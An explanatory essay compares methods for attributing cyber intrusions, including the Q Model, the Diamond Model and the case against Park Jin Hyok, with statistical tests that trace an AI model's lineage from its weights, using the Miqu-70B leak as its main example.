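# Cyber-attack attribution as a model for attributing AI models

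## What does it mean to attribute an attack or a model?

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for an act or who made an artefact. In computer security the act is usually an intrusion into a network, and the network's owner, the police or a government wants to know who did it. Governments and security firms have worked on that question for about two decades and have got better at answering it. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that identifying an attacker might take months of forensic work, if it was possible at all. By 2015 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that most intruders could no longer assume they would go undetected, or that they would stay anonymous if detected. Herbert Lin records both statements in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), along with Clapper's warning a year later that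 proxies and cover organisations would continue to hinder attribution.

People who work with AI models now have a related problem. When a model appears online unnamed, or under a name that somebody doubts, they have to work out where it came from. Cyber investigators seem like the obvious people to learn from. How much they can teach depends partly on the meaning of "who", which can refer to several different parties in both fields.

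### The terms

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations (the architecture) and a very large set of numbers used in them (the weights). The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network predicts text well. Llama 2 70B, a model by the US company Meta, has about 70 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture has the finished model, and can run, copy or change it without asking its maker.

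Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means Meta lets people download its weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a closed model, so users can send text to OpenAI's service and receive text back, but they can't download the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. It can be lengthy and can happen more than once. Llemma, a model for mathematics, is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and this line of descent is Llemma's lineage. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra training at 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 37.5% of what Llama 2 received.

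Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company could put a million questions to a closed model, keep the answers and train its own network on them, starting from random weights. The new model might sound much like the closed one, but none of its weights would come from it, so Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model and its source as independent. Their definition matters in practice because an accusation of copying may refer to either distillation or the reuse of weights.

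### The machine, the person and the responsible party

Lin builds his argument on an invented case. An intruder takes control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is eighty-four. Someone had compromised her computer from another one in Greece, where George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, was at the keyboard. Sergey, the group's leader, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service. Two weeks earlier, Sergey and Ivan had dinner. They did not discuss hacking, but Ivan mentioned that activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

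Attributing an attack can mean identifying a machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party ultimately responsible. Lin does not rank the three. Which one to look for depends on the decision to be made.

A systems administrator who wants to stop the harm needs to identify a machine, and identifying Karen's is enough at first. The main evidence is technical. The San Francisco computer may have a record of the address that connected to it. That address leads to an internet provider, whose logs may identify Karen. The logs may not identify her if the provider has deleted them or shares one address among many customers.

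Prosecuting an intruder, or deterring him from trying again, requires knowing who he is. Technical traces can show that somebody used George's login, but not that it was George. Lin compares this to knowing who owns a car that killed a pedestrian, which does not establish who was driving. Investigators therefore also use evidence about how the operation was conducted and who had the capacity and motive to carry it out. Even a trait as individual as typing rhythm identifies someone only if a database links it to a name. Without that link, investigators can tell that the same person carried out two intrusions, but not who that person is.

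A government that wants to hold another state to account must identify the responsible party, and Lin's case is designed to make that difficult. One could blame Greece for the location, China for George's citizenship, the crime group for its member, or Russia for Ivan's friendship with Sergey. Better forensic evidence would not settle which of them is responsible. Lin sets out a scale, drawn largely from the policy scholar Jason Healey, that runs from a state that cannot detect hackers on its territory, through states that tolerate or encourage them, to a state whose own military or intelligence service does the hacking. Governments have not agreed where on that scale responsibility begins, and Lin expects each to decide based on the facts of the incident.

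An investigator can know whom an intruder works for without knowing who the intruder is, so these answers do not always become less certain the further they are from the machine. In one of the best-known public investigations, the security firm Mandiant reported in 2013 on a group of hackers that it called APT1. Mandiant identified machines and pieced together the online personas of several operators, but could not be sure of their real names. It still claimed high confidence in associating the group with Unit 61398 of the Chinese People's Liberation Army.

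### Four questions about a model

Lin's scheme is about an act. A model is a thing that someone made, and putting it online is a separate act, often by someone else. That leaves four questions to ask about an unidentified model:

- Which earlier weights, if any, does it derive from?
- Who trained the final version? This is the developer.
- Who put the file online? This is the publisher.
- Who is answerable for it?

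Lineage is closest to Lin's machine, since technical comparison is most useful for establishing it and the answer is an object. The publisher corresponds to George at his keyboard. Answerability, like Lin's responsible party, is hard to establish because it depends on rules as much as on facts. The developer has no match among Lin's targets. The closest counterpart would be whoever wrote the malicious program George used, and George may have got it from a stranger.

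### Miqu-70B

All four questions came up in early 2024. The commit history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, begins on 26 January. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the files were posted on about 28 January and that a link appeared the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board, possibly from the same person. miqudev offered the model in three sizes, from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning that somebody had stored the weights at lower precision so that the model would run on smaller machines.

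The model's original description, which survives in Hugging Face's *Create README.md*, gave no developer, base model or licence. Its only clue was a heading with instructions to format prompts in the style of Mistral, a Paris company that had already released two well-regarded open-weight models. The model's name may have been another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Anyone could have written the heading or chosen the name, but the model did well in users' tests, and speculation grew. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose, since the company had first released its Mixtral model as a torrent.

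Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X on 31 January, according to the copy of his post embedded by Dataconomy (2024). He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that the file was a quantised and watermarked copy (a watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its work). He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, to start work quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished on the day it released Mistral 7B.

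Mensch also proposed an edit to the description in the repository under the title "Might consider attribution", using "attribution" in the everyday sense of giving credit. The edit went through, and the repository's history lists both miqudev's name and Mensch's with it. It was a joke, but also a claim of authorship, made from Mensch's own account in the repository that held the file.

An outsider can check fairly well whether Miqu came from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues ran a statistical test that compares the internal arrangement of two models' weights. Its p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models had started from separate random numbers. For Llama 2 70B and a converted copy of Miqu, they report 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is roughly the lower limit of the computer's ordinary arithmetic. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B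 and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 when compared with Llama 2, which are ordinary for unrelated models. The test can't distinguish a fine-tune from two models with a common ancestor, but that hardly matters here, because Meta had published Llama 2 about half a year before Miqu appeared and Mensch himself says that his company started from it.

The test cannot show that Miqu came from Mistral, because that would require comparing it with Mistral's original, which the company had not released. Zhu and colleagues cite Mensch when they call Miqu a Mistral model. His claim is very probably true. The prompt format fits, the detail about Llama 2 held up, and admitting that a customer had lost control of the file was mildly embarrassing. But Mistral may also have gained from claiming the model, which was getting good reviews. Several users in the Hugging Face thread under Mensch's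 edit, *Might consider attribution*, thought the affair was excellent publicity for the company.

The story about the employee is weaker. It relies on Mensch's word, and he named neither the customer nor the person. Mistral also had an interest in ending the rumour that the company itself had leaked the model. Mistral may have been able to tell from the watermark whose copy this was, but Mensch did not say whether it could.

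If Mensch is right, the file can be attributed to three parties. Meta made the weights it started from, Mistral trained the final version, and a customer's employee put it online. Who is answerable depends on the complaint. If Meta had thought that someone had breached the Llama 2 licence, it would have approached Mistral. Mistral's grievance was with the employee and perhaps the customer. A person harmed by something the model wrote would have had a harder time deciding whom to blame, and no test on the weights would have helped. Mistral did not pursue its grievance, at least in public. Mensch asked for credit, and The Decoder saw no sign that the company meant to have the file removed.

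### Why anyone needs the answer

After a leak, the owner usually recognises its own model and wants to find out who published it. The number of suspects can be very large. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its US developer, Anthropic, had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people across those companies probably had access. The group had gained use of the model, not a copy of its weights. But if a file of weights had been available to that many people and then appeared online, comparing the weights could have identified the model while leaving all of those people under suspicion.

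In cases of undeclared training, the publisher is known but the model's lineage is disputed. A company announces a model as its own work, and a rival or an auditor suspects that it began from someone else's weights. Zhu and colleagues propose their tests for independent auditors. The tests still work after a lot of further training; they identified Llemma as a relative of Llama 2 despite its 750 billion extra tokens. They would not detect that a company had distilled a rival's model into a randomly initialized network, so an auditor who suspects this needs other evidence.

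Licences are the remaining reason. Developers such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek release weights under custom terms, and Zhu and colleagues mention enforcing such terms as a use for their work. A test can show that one model descends from another, but open-weight licences often permit this, so the original model's owner still has to identify who developed the descendant and show which term that developer broke.

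People who build on a model also need to know its origin, because they cannot tell what terms apply to a file until they know whose it is. In the Hugging Face thread, one user asked for a licence for Miqu and suggested "apache-2.0-but-leaked", a name based on a common open-source licence. Others built on Miqu without a licence. *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, a Hugging Face page, describes a larger model that somebody made by stacking overlapping runs of Miqu's layers. The page credits Mistral AI for the original, miqudev for the leaked file and a user called 152334H for a converted copy, but it does not credit Meta.

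## How do investigators work out who was behind an intrusion?

In Lin's invented example, readers are told that Ivan had dinner with Sergey. Real investigators start with less, perhaps an odd file on one computer or a record of a connection to an address that nobody in the company recognises. Getting from there to a name takes several kinds of specialist. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how the specialists' work fits together, in a scheme called the Q Model, mainly because it consists of questions.

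Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, both then at King's College London, drew on published reports and on interviews and group sessions with analysts. They chose not to make a flowchart or checklist because the analysts had told them that cases vary too much for any fixed order of steps.

### The Q Model

At the technical layer, which Rid and Buchanan also call tactical, forensic specialists and malware analysts examine the victim's computers and logs to work out how the intruder carried out the attack. They usually start from an indicator, an observable trace that links an event to an actor. It may be a single item, such as an internet address, or a habit, such as a particular style of deceptive email followed by remote connections to other computers on the network. It may also be a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, which lets an administrator recognise a known malicious program.

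Investigators then ask more specific questions, such as how the intruder got in. The people who broke into the security firm RSA sent a few junior employees an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan", and one of them retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attachment. Investigators also ask what the intruder was looking for. An espionage operation called Ouroboros used code that searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". To find out who controls the machines behind an attack, investigators can use the registration records that a rented server leaves with its provider, while a machine the intruder owns may reveal the intruder's location. They also look at the hours the intruder keeps. US prosecutors noted in 2014 that a group of Chinese officers had set their systems to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

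Shared code is stronger evidence of who was behind an intrusion when few people have access to that code. Many intruders use the same widely available tools, so an investigator who finds one on a network learns little about who put it there. But Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, shared key modules with an espionage program called Duqu. Those modules were not in general circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs.

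Much of the best evidence comes from carelessness. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post asking for technical help. That post gave an email address containing his real name.

Analysts at the operational layer combine the technical findings with political and other information to build competing explanations of what the operation was and what sort of organisation could have run it. Stuxnet's developers, for example, needed the technical parameters of the centrifuges at Natanz and would have had to test the program on machines of the same type. Rid and Buchanan thought that few governments, and probably nobody else, could do this.

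Operational analysts also ask whether an incident is part of a larger operation. The RSA theft makes more sense as part of one, since intruders reportedly used what they learned there to enter Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. Some of these questions require knowledge that a malware specialist is unlikely to have. When researchers found a program called Gauss in Lebanese banks in 2012, observers who knew something about Lebanon suspected that somebody was tracing Hezbollah's money.

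At the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and how much it matters. Rid and Buchanan also want them to challenge their own staff's case, and to have a second team repeat the whole investigation if the stakes are high enough. Certainty tends to fall at this level, although Mandiant's work on APT1 showed that it doesn't always. An investigator may be able to work out the method of entry from files on a disk, but a motive is a hypothesis that even extensive forensic detail may do little to confirm.

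Investigators can move back and forth between the layers. Suppose an intrusion causes a brief power cut. Rid and Buchanan point out that this could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or an accident caused by someone exploring an unfamiliar network. Officials need to know which before they respond, so the forensic team would have to go back to the logs to see what commands the intruder gave. Work can also begin at the top layer, when an informant or a political crisis leads an agency to expect an intrusion before any computer shows signs of one.

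Rid and Buchanan use Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998, to show how far an investigation can extend beyond technical evidence. Investigators began with the FBI's forensic data, then turned to intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of particular buildings, in which they looked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources "aperture". The investigators had to widen it to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan therefore expect states with good intelligence agencies to do better than security firms at the hardest cases.

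Working down from politics can also mislead investigators, because they may see what they expect to find. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists attacked the national oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders.

Investigators sometimes have to identify a person before they can identify an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, noticed the handle "cpyy" in a set of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected it to Chen Ping. Chen had put photographs online, some of them in a folder named "office", and Hartley matched the buildings in them to the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree. They also report that some security firms, including FireEye and Kaspersky, are more sceptical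 than others about the value of such research.

### Indicators and the Diamond Model

*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the US intelligence community issued in 2018, lists five kinds of indicator: tradecraft, infrastructure, malware, intent and outside sources. Tradecraft means an intruder's habits, such as a preferred style of deceptive email. Infrastructure is the servers, domains and addresses the intruder uses. Analysts infer intent from the choice of targets and the political setting. Outside sources include reports from security firms. In the Q Model, malware and infrastructure belong mostly to the technical layer, and intent to the strategic one.

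Security firms often use another scheme, the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes an intrusion by four linked features, which are an adversary, a capability (such as a piece of malware), infrastructure and a victim. An analyst can use what is known about one feature to learn about another. For example, malware found on a victim's computer might contain an address, and the analyst can find more victims by looking for other computers that contacted it.

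Intent is not one of the Diamond Model's four features, and neither those features nor the guide's list shows how strongly a particular match supports an attribution. Rid and Buchanan doubted that anyone could calculate this. They thought even the model's mathematical notation might suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

### Clusters before names

Before naming an organisation, analysts usually look for incidents that share malware, infrastructure, habits or types of victim, and treat them as the work of one group without knowing who is in it. A group that runs long campaigns of this kind is usually called an "advanced persistent threat", the APT in APT1. Rid and Buchanan also mention a group that the security firm Symantec tracked as Elderwood, which was known for its unusually frequent use of rare software flaws and its interest in defence, technology and non-profit organisations.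 Firms use different methods to group incidents, so a campaign in one company's reports may be larger or smaller in another's.

Grouping related intrusions into a cluster lets analysts pool small amounts of evidence. One intrusion may leave only an address and a file, but over ten intrusions the same people have more chances to make a mistake that helps identify them. If an analyst adds an unrelated incident to the cluster, the error affects every later conclusion about the group.

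In 2026, *Threat Attribution Framework*, by Stephen Hilt of TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, described one firm's attribution procedure. Analysts first give related activity a temporary label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007. "Earth" stands for espionage, other elements stand for money, destruction or political activism, and the number only distinguishes one cluster from another. Analysts add evidence as they find it, arrange it by the Diamond Model's four features and try to build the strongest alternative explanation. A review board gives the group a permanent name only if long-term evidence, such as custom tools and consistent targeting, supports it across several features.

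Even a permanent name does not identify the organisation behind a group. Hilt gives the example "Earth Demon", and TrendAI chooses its names to avoid any association with a country. The company had more than 230 such groups on record when Hilt wrote. Linking one of them to a particular ministry or criminal gang requires further evidence.

Hilt's analysts grade evidence on a scale adapted from the Admiralty System. They grade the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. A custom malware loader (a program that installs other malware) starts at A2, and repeated targeting of one industry starts at B2. A single internet address gets D4, "not usually reliable" and "doubtful", because intruders rent, share and discard addresses. The grades stay fixed during the analysis so that two analysts treat the same type of evidence alike.

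A fixed grade sensibly guards against an analyst's enthusiasm, but it blurs the distinction between how reliable a source is and how much can be inferred from it. If the firm's own sensors record an address, the source is very reliable, and Hilt ranks such data highest, but the inference from the address to a person is weak. A fixed grade also treats a server that anyone can rent by the hour like an address that belongs to a government office. Hilt answers that confidence comes from many pieces of evidence together. That works if the pieces are independent, which can be hard to establish.

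### The case against Park Jin Hyok

In September 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer (*North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). The complaint covers three attacks. In November 2014 intruders who had stolen films and confidential records from Sony Pictures left thousands of its computers unusable. In February 2016 thieves used Bangladesh Bank's payment system to send $81 million of the bank's money to accounts in the Philippines. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world.

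The US government had blamed North Korea for the Sony attack long before the charges, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *North Korean charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* recalled. In December 2014, the FBI issued a short statement that cited similarities in code and overlapping internet addresses but didn't set out the comparison. Many security specialists were unconvinced, objecting that hackers share and resell code, that an address may belong to a machine someone else has taken over, and that the attackers had at first asked for money and said nothing about a film. Some suspected a former Sony employee.

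FBI agent Nathan Shields swore the affidavit behind *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), drawing on about 100 search warrants for about 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on some 85 formal requests to foreign countries. No security firm could have gathered evidence that widely. Shields could also build on the work of private researchers, who had already attributed the attacks on Sony and Bangladesh Bank, among others, to a set of hackers they called the Lazarus Group.

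The attackers had overwritten so much data at Sony that a full reconstruction was impossible. But on one employee's hard drive, a forensic team recovered an email of 25 September 2014 with a link to what looked like a set of video clips. The file was malware that tried to connect to five addresses. Sony's computers had contacted one of these, in China, seven times between 26 September and 6 October. Another piece of malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers, so the attackers had probably spent some time exploring the network. This shows how outsiders could have carried out the attack without an insider's help, though it doesn't rule out such help.

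#### Shared code

Several links between the attacks are in the malware. The intruders at Sony and Bangladesh Bank used versions of the same backdoor, a program that lets a hacker return to a compromised computer. The backdoor disguised its traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection.

Another link is an unusual routine for deleting files. It overwrites a file with random data, renames it with the same number of random lowercase letters, and then deletes it. Forensic analysts found this routine in malware at Bangladesh Bank and at banks in Vietnam and the Philippines. It is connected to Sony less directly, through a file that an unknown person uploaded to VirusTotal, an online malware repository. That file contained the same routine and shared a framework with a worm on Sony's network.

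The most striking match is between two passwords. The intruders needed a 24-character password to install one backdoor at Bangladesh Bank. A foreign agency had found a similar program in what Shields calls a separate North Korean hacking incident, and its password ended in the same 21 characters. Neither password was public at the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation, but the match links the intrusion to North Korea only if the foreign agency attributed its own case correctly, and Shields does not explain how the agency reached that conclusion.

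For WannaCry, Shields's summary relies on technical similarities. One is a data table that analysts found in backdoors recovered from Sony and two Asian banks, and in an early version of WannaCry from about February 2017. None of those backdoors used the table. Shields infers that the programmers built all these programs from a common library and left the table in by accident.

He concedes that any one of these matches might mean only that someone had shared or sold the source code, but he finds them convincing together because they point to a group with access to one library. That partly answers the critics of 2014. However, the matches are not fully independent, because anyone who had obtained the whole library would also have the deletion routine, the disguised traffic and the data table. The WannaCry link is open to this objection to the extent that it depends on such matches. WannaCry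 was also a worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, so investigators could learn less from its victims than from people an intruder had chosen and written to.

#### Accounts and addresses

The email accounts are better evidence than the malware that the same people attacked Sony and Bangladesh Bank, because someone might buy another group's malware but would have little reason to take over its half-used email accounts. One account, watsonhenny, appears to have signed up for a Sony file-sharing service in September 2014. By June 2015 its address book contained 37 addresses at Bangladesh Bank. Another, yardgen, had sent a practice version of a fake Facebook alert addressed to an actor in a Sony film. In January 2015 yardgen sent job applications to 16 addresses at the bank, with a link to a supposed résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download it. Two belonged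 to people yardgen had emailed, and the third was used by someone in watsonhenny's address book.

Investigators extended the cluster further through shared infrastructure, as the Diamond Model suggests. An application had crashed on a Bangladesh Bank computer in January 2016 and left a copy of its memory on the disk. The FBI found two internet domains in that copy. Someone was managing these and many other domains from the same device or set of devices. The others included domains that analysts found in malware at the Philippine bank, and domains that computers at a South American currency exchange and a British television company had tried to reach. The exchange had already come up in the inquiry because an intruder had tried to log in to Bangladesh Bank's payment system under the exchange's name. Shields thinks the intruder had confused two of his targets.

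This group would have been hard to classify early on under Hilt's scheme. It destroyed data at Sony, stole from banks and tried to get into defence contractors, so an analyst who sorted incidents by motive might have put them in three clusters.

IP addresses also point towards North Korea. An address registered in Pyongyang scanned one of Sony's web servers on 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became public. Shields found the same few North Korean addresses behind many of the accounts, sometimes directly and sometimes through a commercial service that hides a user's location. In late March 2016 the activity on four addresses moved to four others, each higher than the old one by the same amount, as if an office had renumbered its machines. People using the addresses also looked up North Korean television and food supplies. To produce this record, an outsider would have had to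 control several of these computers for years and behave like the people who worked there, not just hijack one computer for an afternoon. Hilt's standard grade for an address would considerably undervalue this evidence.

#### Motive, and Park himself

*The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un, was due in US cinemas on 25 December 2014. North Korea had threatened a "merciless response" that summer. The attackers' first message to Sony, on 21 November, demanded money, and the earliest message Shields quotes that mentions a film is from 8 December. In 2014 it was therefore reasonable to doubt that North Korea was responsible, because opportunists could have started mentioning the film after journalists suggested it as a motive.

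The account records largely remove that doubt. The user of a Facebook account under the name "Andoson David" was researching Sony and *The Interview* from 2 September, and that day sent a link to malware to someone involved in the production. Two days later the same user began to research Mammoth Screen, a British company that was planning a series about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. A North Korean spokesman had denounced the series on 31 August. Intruders got into Mammoth Screen's network. In December members of the group sent malware to employees of AMC Theatres, a US cinema chain that was going to show the film, apparently without success. Few people apart from the North Korean government objected to both the film and the series.

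Motive is much weaker evidence in the other two attacks. Many people would have a motive to steal $81 million. Shields attributes the bank theft to the same group because of the accounts, domains and code, which are also the evidence for the North Korean connection.

Shields links the group to Park through a persona, a method Hartley also used. An account in the name of Kim Hyon Woo, probably an alias, had registered the "Andoson David" page. That account had several connections to one that Park used for work at Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company, and Park used such work accounts under his own name. He had been part of a team of programmers in Dalian, China, who did ordinary jobs for paying clients, and he appears to have gone home before the attack on Sony. One of the North Korean addresses was used both for hacking and for logging in to the company's accounts.

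Shields acknowledges that several people may have used one account and that others may have used Park's. The evidence that the organisation was responsible is therefore stronger than the evidence that Park wrote any particular email or program. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which doesn't require them to show that he carried out the intrusions himself.

Readers of the complaint still have to take a good deal on trust. Shields replaces the key North Korean addresses with numbered labels and summarises most of the providers' records. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that officials believed Park was in North Korea, and no court could test the evidence while he stayed there. Much of the best evidence, including everything from the banks, dates from after the FBI's statement. The complaint makes it hard to maintain that someone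 else attacked Sony, but the critics of December 2014 were right that the FBI had shown them very little.

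## What can a model's weights show about their origin?

Shields could argue that two passwords with the same 21-character ending were no coincidence, but he couldn't calculate the odds of a coincidence for most of his evidence. An analyst comparing two models' weights can sometimes calculate those odds. Training starts from random numbers drawn in well-known ways, so the analyst can work out how closely two unrelated models would resemble each other by chance. If the actual resemblance is much closer than that, the analyst can conclude only that the models share some ancestry.

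### Shuffling a model

The independence test by Zhu and colleagues, which linked Miqu to Llama 2, has as its null hypothesis that the two models started from separate random initialisations. Only the initialisation counts as random, so two models trained on the same data with the same settings are still independent if each developer drew new starting weights. The null hypothesis is false if one model is a fine-tune of the other, or if both are fine-tunes of a third, because the two then share the same starting weights.

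To test whether two models were trained independently, an analyst needs to know how similar independent models usually are. The analyst could retrain one of the models a thousand times from new random starting weights, but a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Zhu and colleagues avoid the retraining by using a symmetry in the design of neural networks.

Llama 2 7B is a stack of 32 blocks, each containing a layer of 11,008 hidden units. Each hidden unit uses its incoming weights to compute a number from the block's input, then passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The block adds up the units' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. If someone swaps units 5 and 900 in the same block, along with all their weights, the file changes but the model's behavior doesn't.

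The order of the units is also random. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, so every order is equally probable before training. The usual training algorithms then adjust each unit without regard to its position in the list, so shuffling the units before training would give the same model as shuffling them afterwards. A shuffled copy of a finished model is therefore exactly as probable an outcome of training as the model itself, and the analyst can make one with almost no computation.

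This argument would fail for an algorithm that gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position. It would also fail for dropout, which switches off random units during training, but Zhu and colleagues have a more general version of the proof that covers dropout.

Call the two models A and B. The analyst chooses a measure of similarity that compares them position by position, so that A's first unit is set against B's first unit, and so on. They calculate it for A and B as they are, then shuffle A's units m times and calculate the similarity of each shuffled copy to B. If the models are independent, nothing in B can depend on the order of A's units. The real A is then just one of m + 1 equally probable versions, and its similarity to B is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last. This gives the p-value:

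p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as the real A) / (m + 1)

The 1 in the numerator stands for the real A, and because of it p can never be zero.

In an invented example, the models have a single layer of 20 hidden units, which can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, and m is 999. Suppose first that B is a fine-tune of A. Fine-tuning has altered the weights slightly but left every unit in its place, so the average correlation between units in the same position is 0.95. A random shuffle leaves only about one unit in 20 where it was, and the best of the 999 shuffled copies scores 0.31. No copy scores as high as the real A, so p = (1 + 0)/1,000 = 0.001. Now suppose that B had its own initialisation. The real pair scores 0.02, and 411 of the copies do at least as well, so p = (1 + 411)/1,000 = 0.412, which gives no reason to doubt that the models are independent.

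The 0.001 means that an independent pair would produce a result this extreme once in a thousand tests. The probability that these two models are independent is a separate quantity, which also depends on what else the analyst knows.

The proof requires assumptions about how A's developer trained it, but none about B. A company that suspects another developer's model is a copy of its own can therefore run the test with its own model as A, without relying on anything the other developer says. The other developer can still escape detection by fine-tuning A and then shuffling its hidden units. Shuffling doesn't change the model's behavior, but the model's units no longer line up with A's.

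### The results on 21 models

With 999 copies the p-value can't go below 0.001, and lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many copies. For most of their results, Zhu and colleagues use a shortcut that needs no copies. A program pairs each hidden unit in A with a unit in B to make the paired weights as similar as possible overall. In a fine-tune, each unit normally pairs with the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, and a standard formula gives how often a random shuffle would come this close to the original order.

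Each block gives its own p-value. These p-values are independent because each block can be shuffled without changing the others, so Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique, can combine them into one. With dozens of blocks, the combined p-value can be as small as the computer can represent, as it was for Miqu.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 public models with the Llama 2 7B architecture. They count 12 as fine-tunes of Llama 2, but that must include Llama 2 itself, because 13 related models would form 78 pairs and they report only 69 related pairs among all 21 models. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The other 141 pairs were independent. Llama 2 and Amber, an openly documented model that another group trained from scratch, had a p-value of 0.36 when the test compared weights and 0.88 when it compared the hidden units' activity.

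Comparing the models' outputs was less successful. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' next-token predictions were, and found that Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than Amber was. Fine-tuning on program code had changed Code Llama's behaviour considerably, but its ancestry was still easy to detect in the weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether two independent models could look related because they had learned the same things. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data, and compared them at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The p-values were scattered as expected for independent models, mostly between 0.06 and 0.9.

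### When the architectures differ or someone has hidden the match

A second version of the test works even if someone has shuffled the hidden units. In Llama-style blocks, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the two results. Anyone who reorders the units without changing the model's behaviour has to move both sets in the same way. Zhu and colleagues therefore feed ordinary text to both models and pair up their units twice, once by each set of results. The two pairings should agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are unrelated.

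No one has proved that this version gives exact p-values, but there is evidence that its output behaves like one. Over the 141 independent pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and for the related pairs they were practically zero. Zhu and colleagues also imitated a fairly determined adversary. They took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and in each of its 32 blocks in turn replaced the hidden layer with a new one twice as wide, trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected the relationship every time. A cleverer disguise might work, since nobody can list every way of rewriting a network without changing its output.

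The second version also works on models of different sizes, and can show which parts of one model came from the other. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning, or cutting down, Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which blocks had survived. Each hidden layer had shrunk from 14,336 units to 8,192, and in the first block the surviving units seemed to come from throughout the original layer. Older designs such as GPT-2 lack the double set of weights, so the researchers first train a substitute layer that has it to imitate the original. This gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor.

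### Traces of the random seed

Developers generate a model's starting weights from a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used. In *SeedPrints*, Tong et al. (2026) claim to recognise a model by the effects of its seed, from before training begins until after fine-tuning. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain why these effects exist.

An untrained model predicts some tokens far more often than others, even when its input is random. Li and colleagues gave 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. When seed 42 was used to generate the starting weights, the most frequent prediction was always token 23,062, for both short and long sequences. With seed 43 it was always token 20,694, which made up as much as 10% of the predictions. The network's layers push the internal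 representation of almost any input in the same direction, and the random starting weights determine that direction.

Training hides this bias but does not quite remove it. To detect it, Li and colleagues feed the same random input to two models and record the values in their last hidden layer. They select the positions where both models give unusually high values on average, and measure how closely the two models' values correlate at each position. The null hypothesis is that these correlations are no higher than those between unrelated models, which Li and colleagues represent with two tables of random noise. They accept a shared origin if p is below 0.01. The method requires hidden-layer values from both models, so in practice the analyst must have their weights.

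In tests on four small models with different random seeds, the method matched each trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values of 0.003 or less. It did not match any trained model to another's untrained version, even though all four had learned from the same data in the same order. The lowest p-value among these mismatched pairs, from one of the two statistical tests, was 0.035. On full-sized models, the method identified Llama 2 as the base of fine-tunes such as Vicuna and WizardMath, with p-values far below any reasonable threshold.

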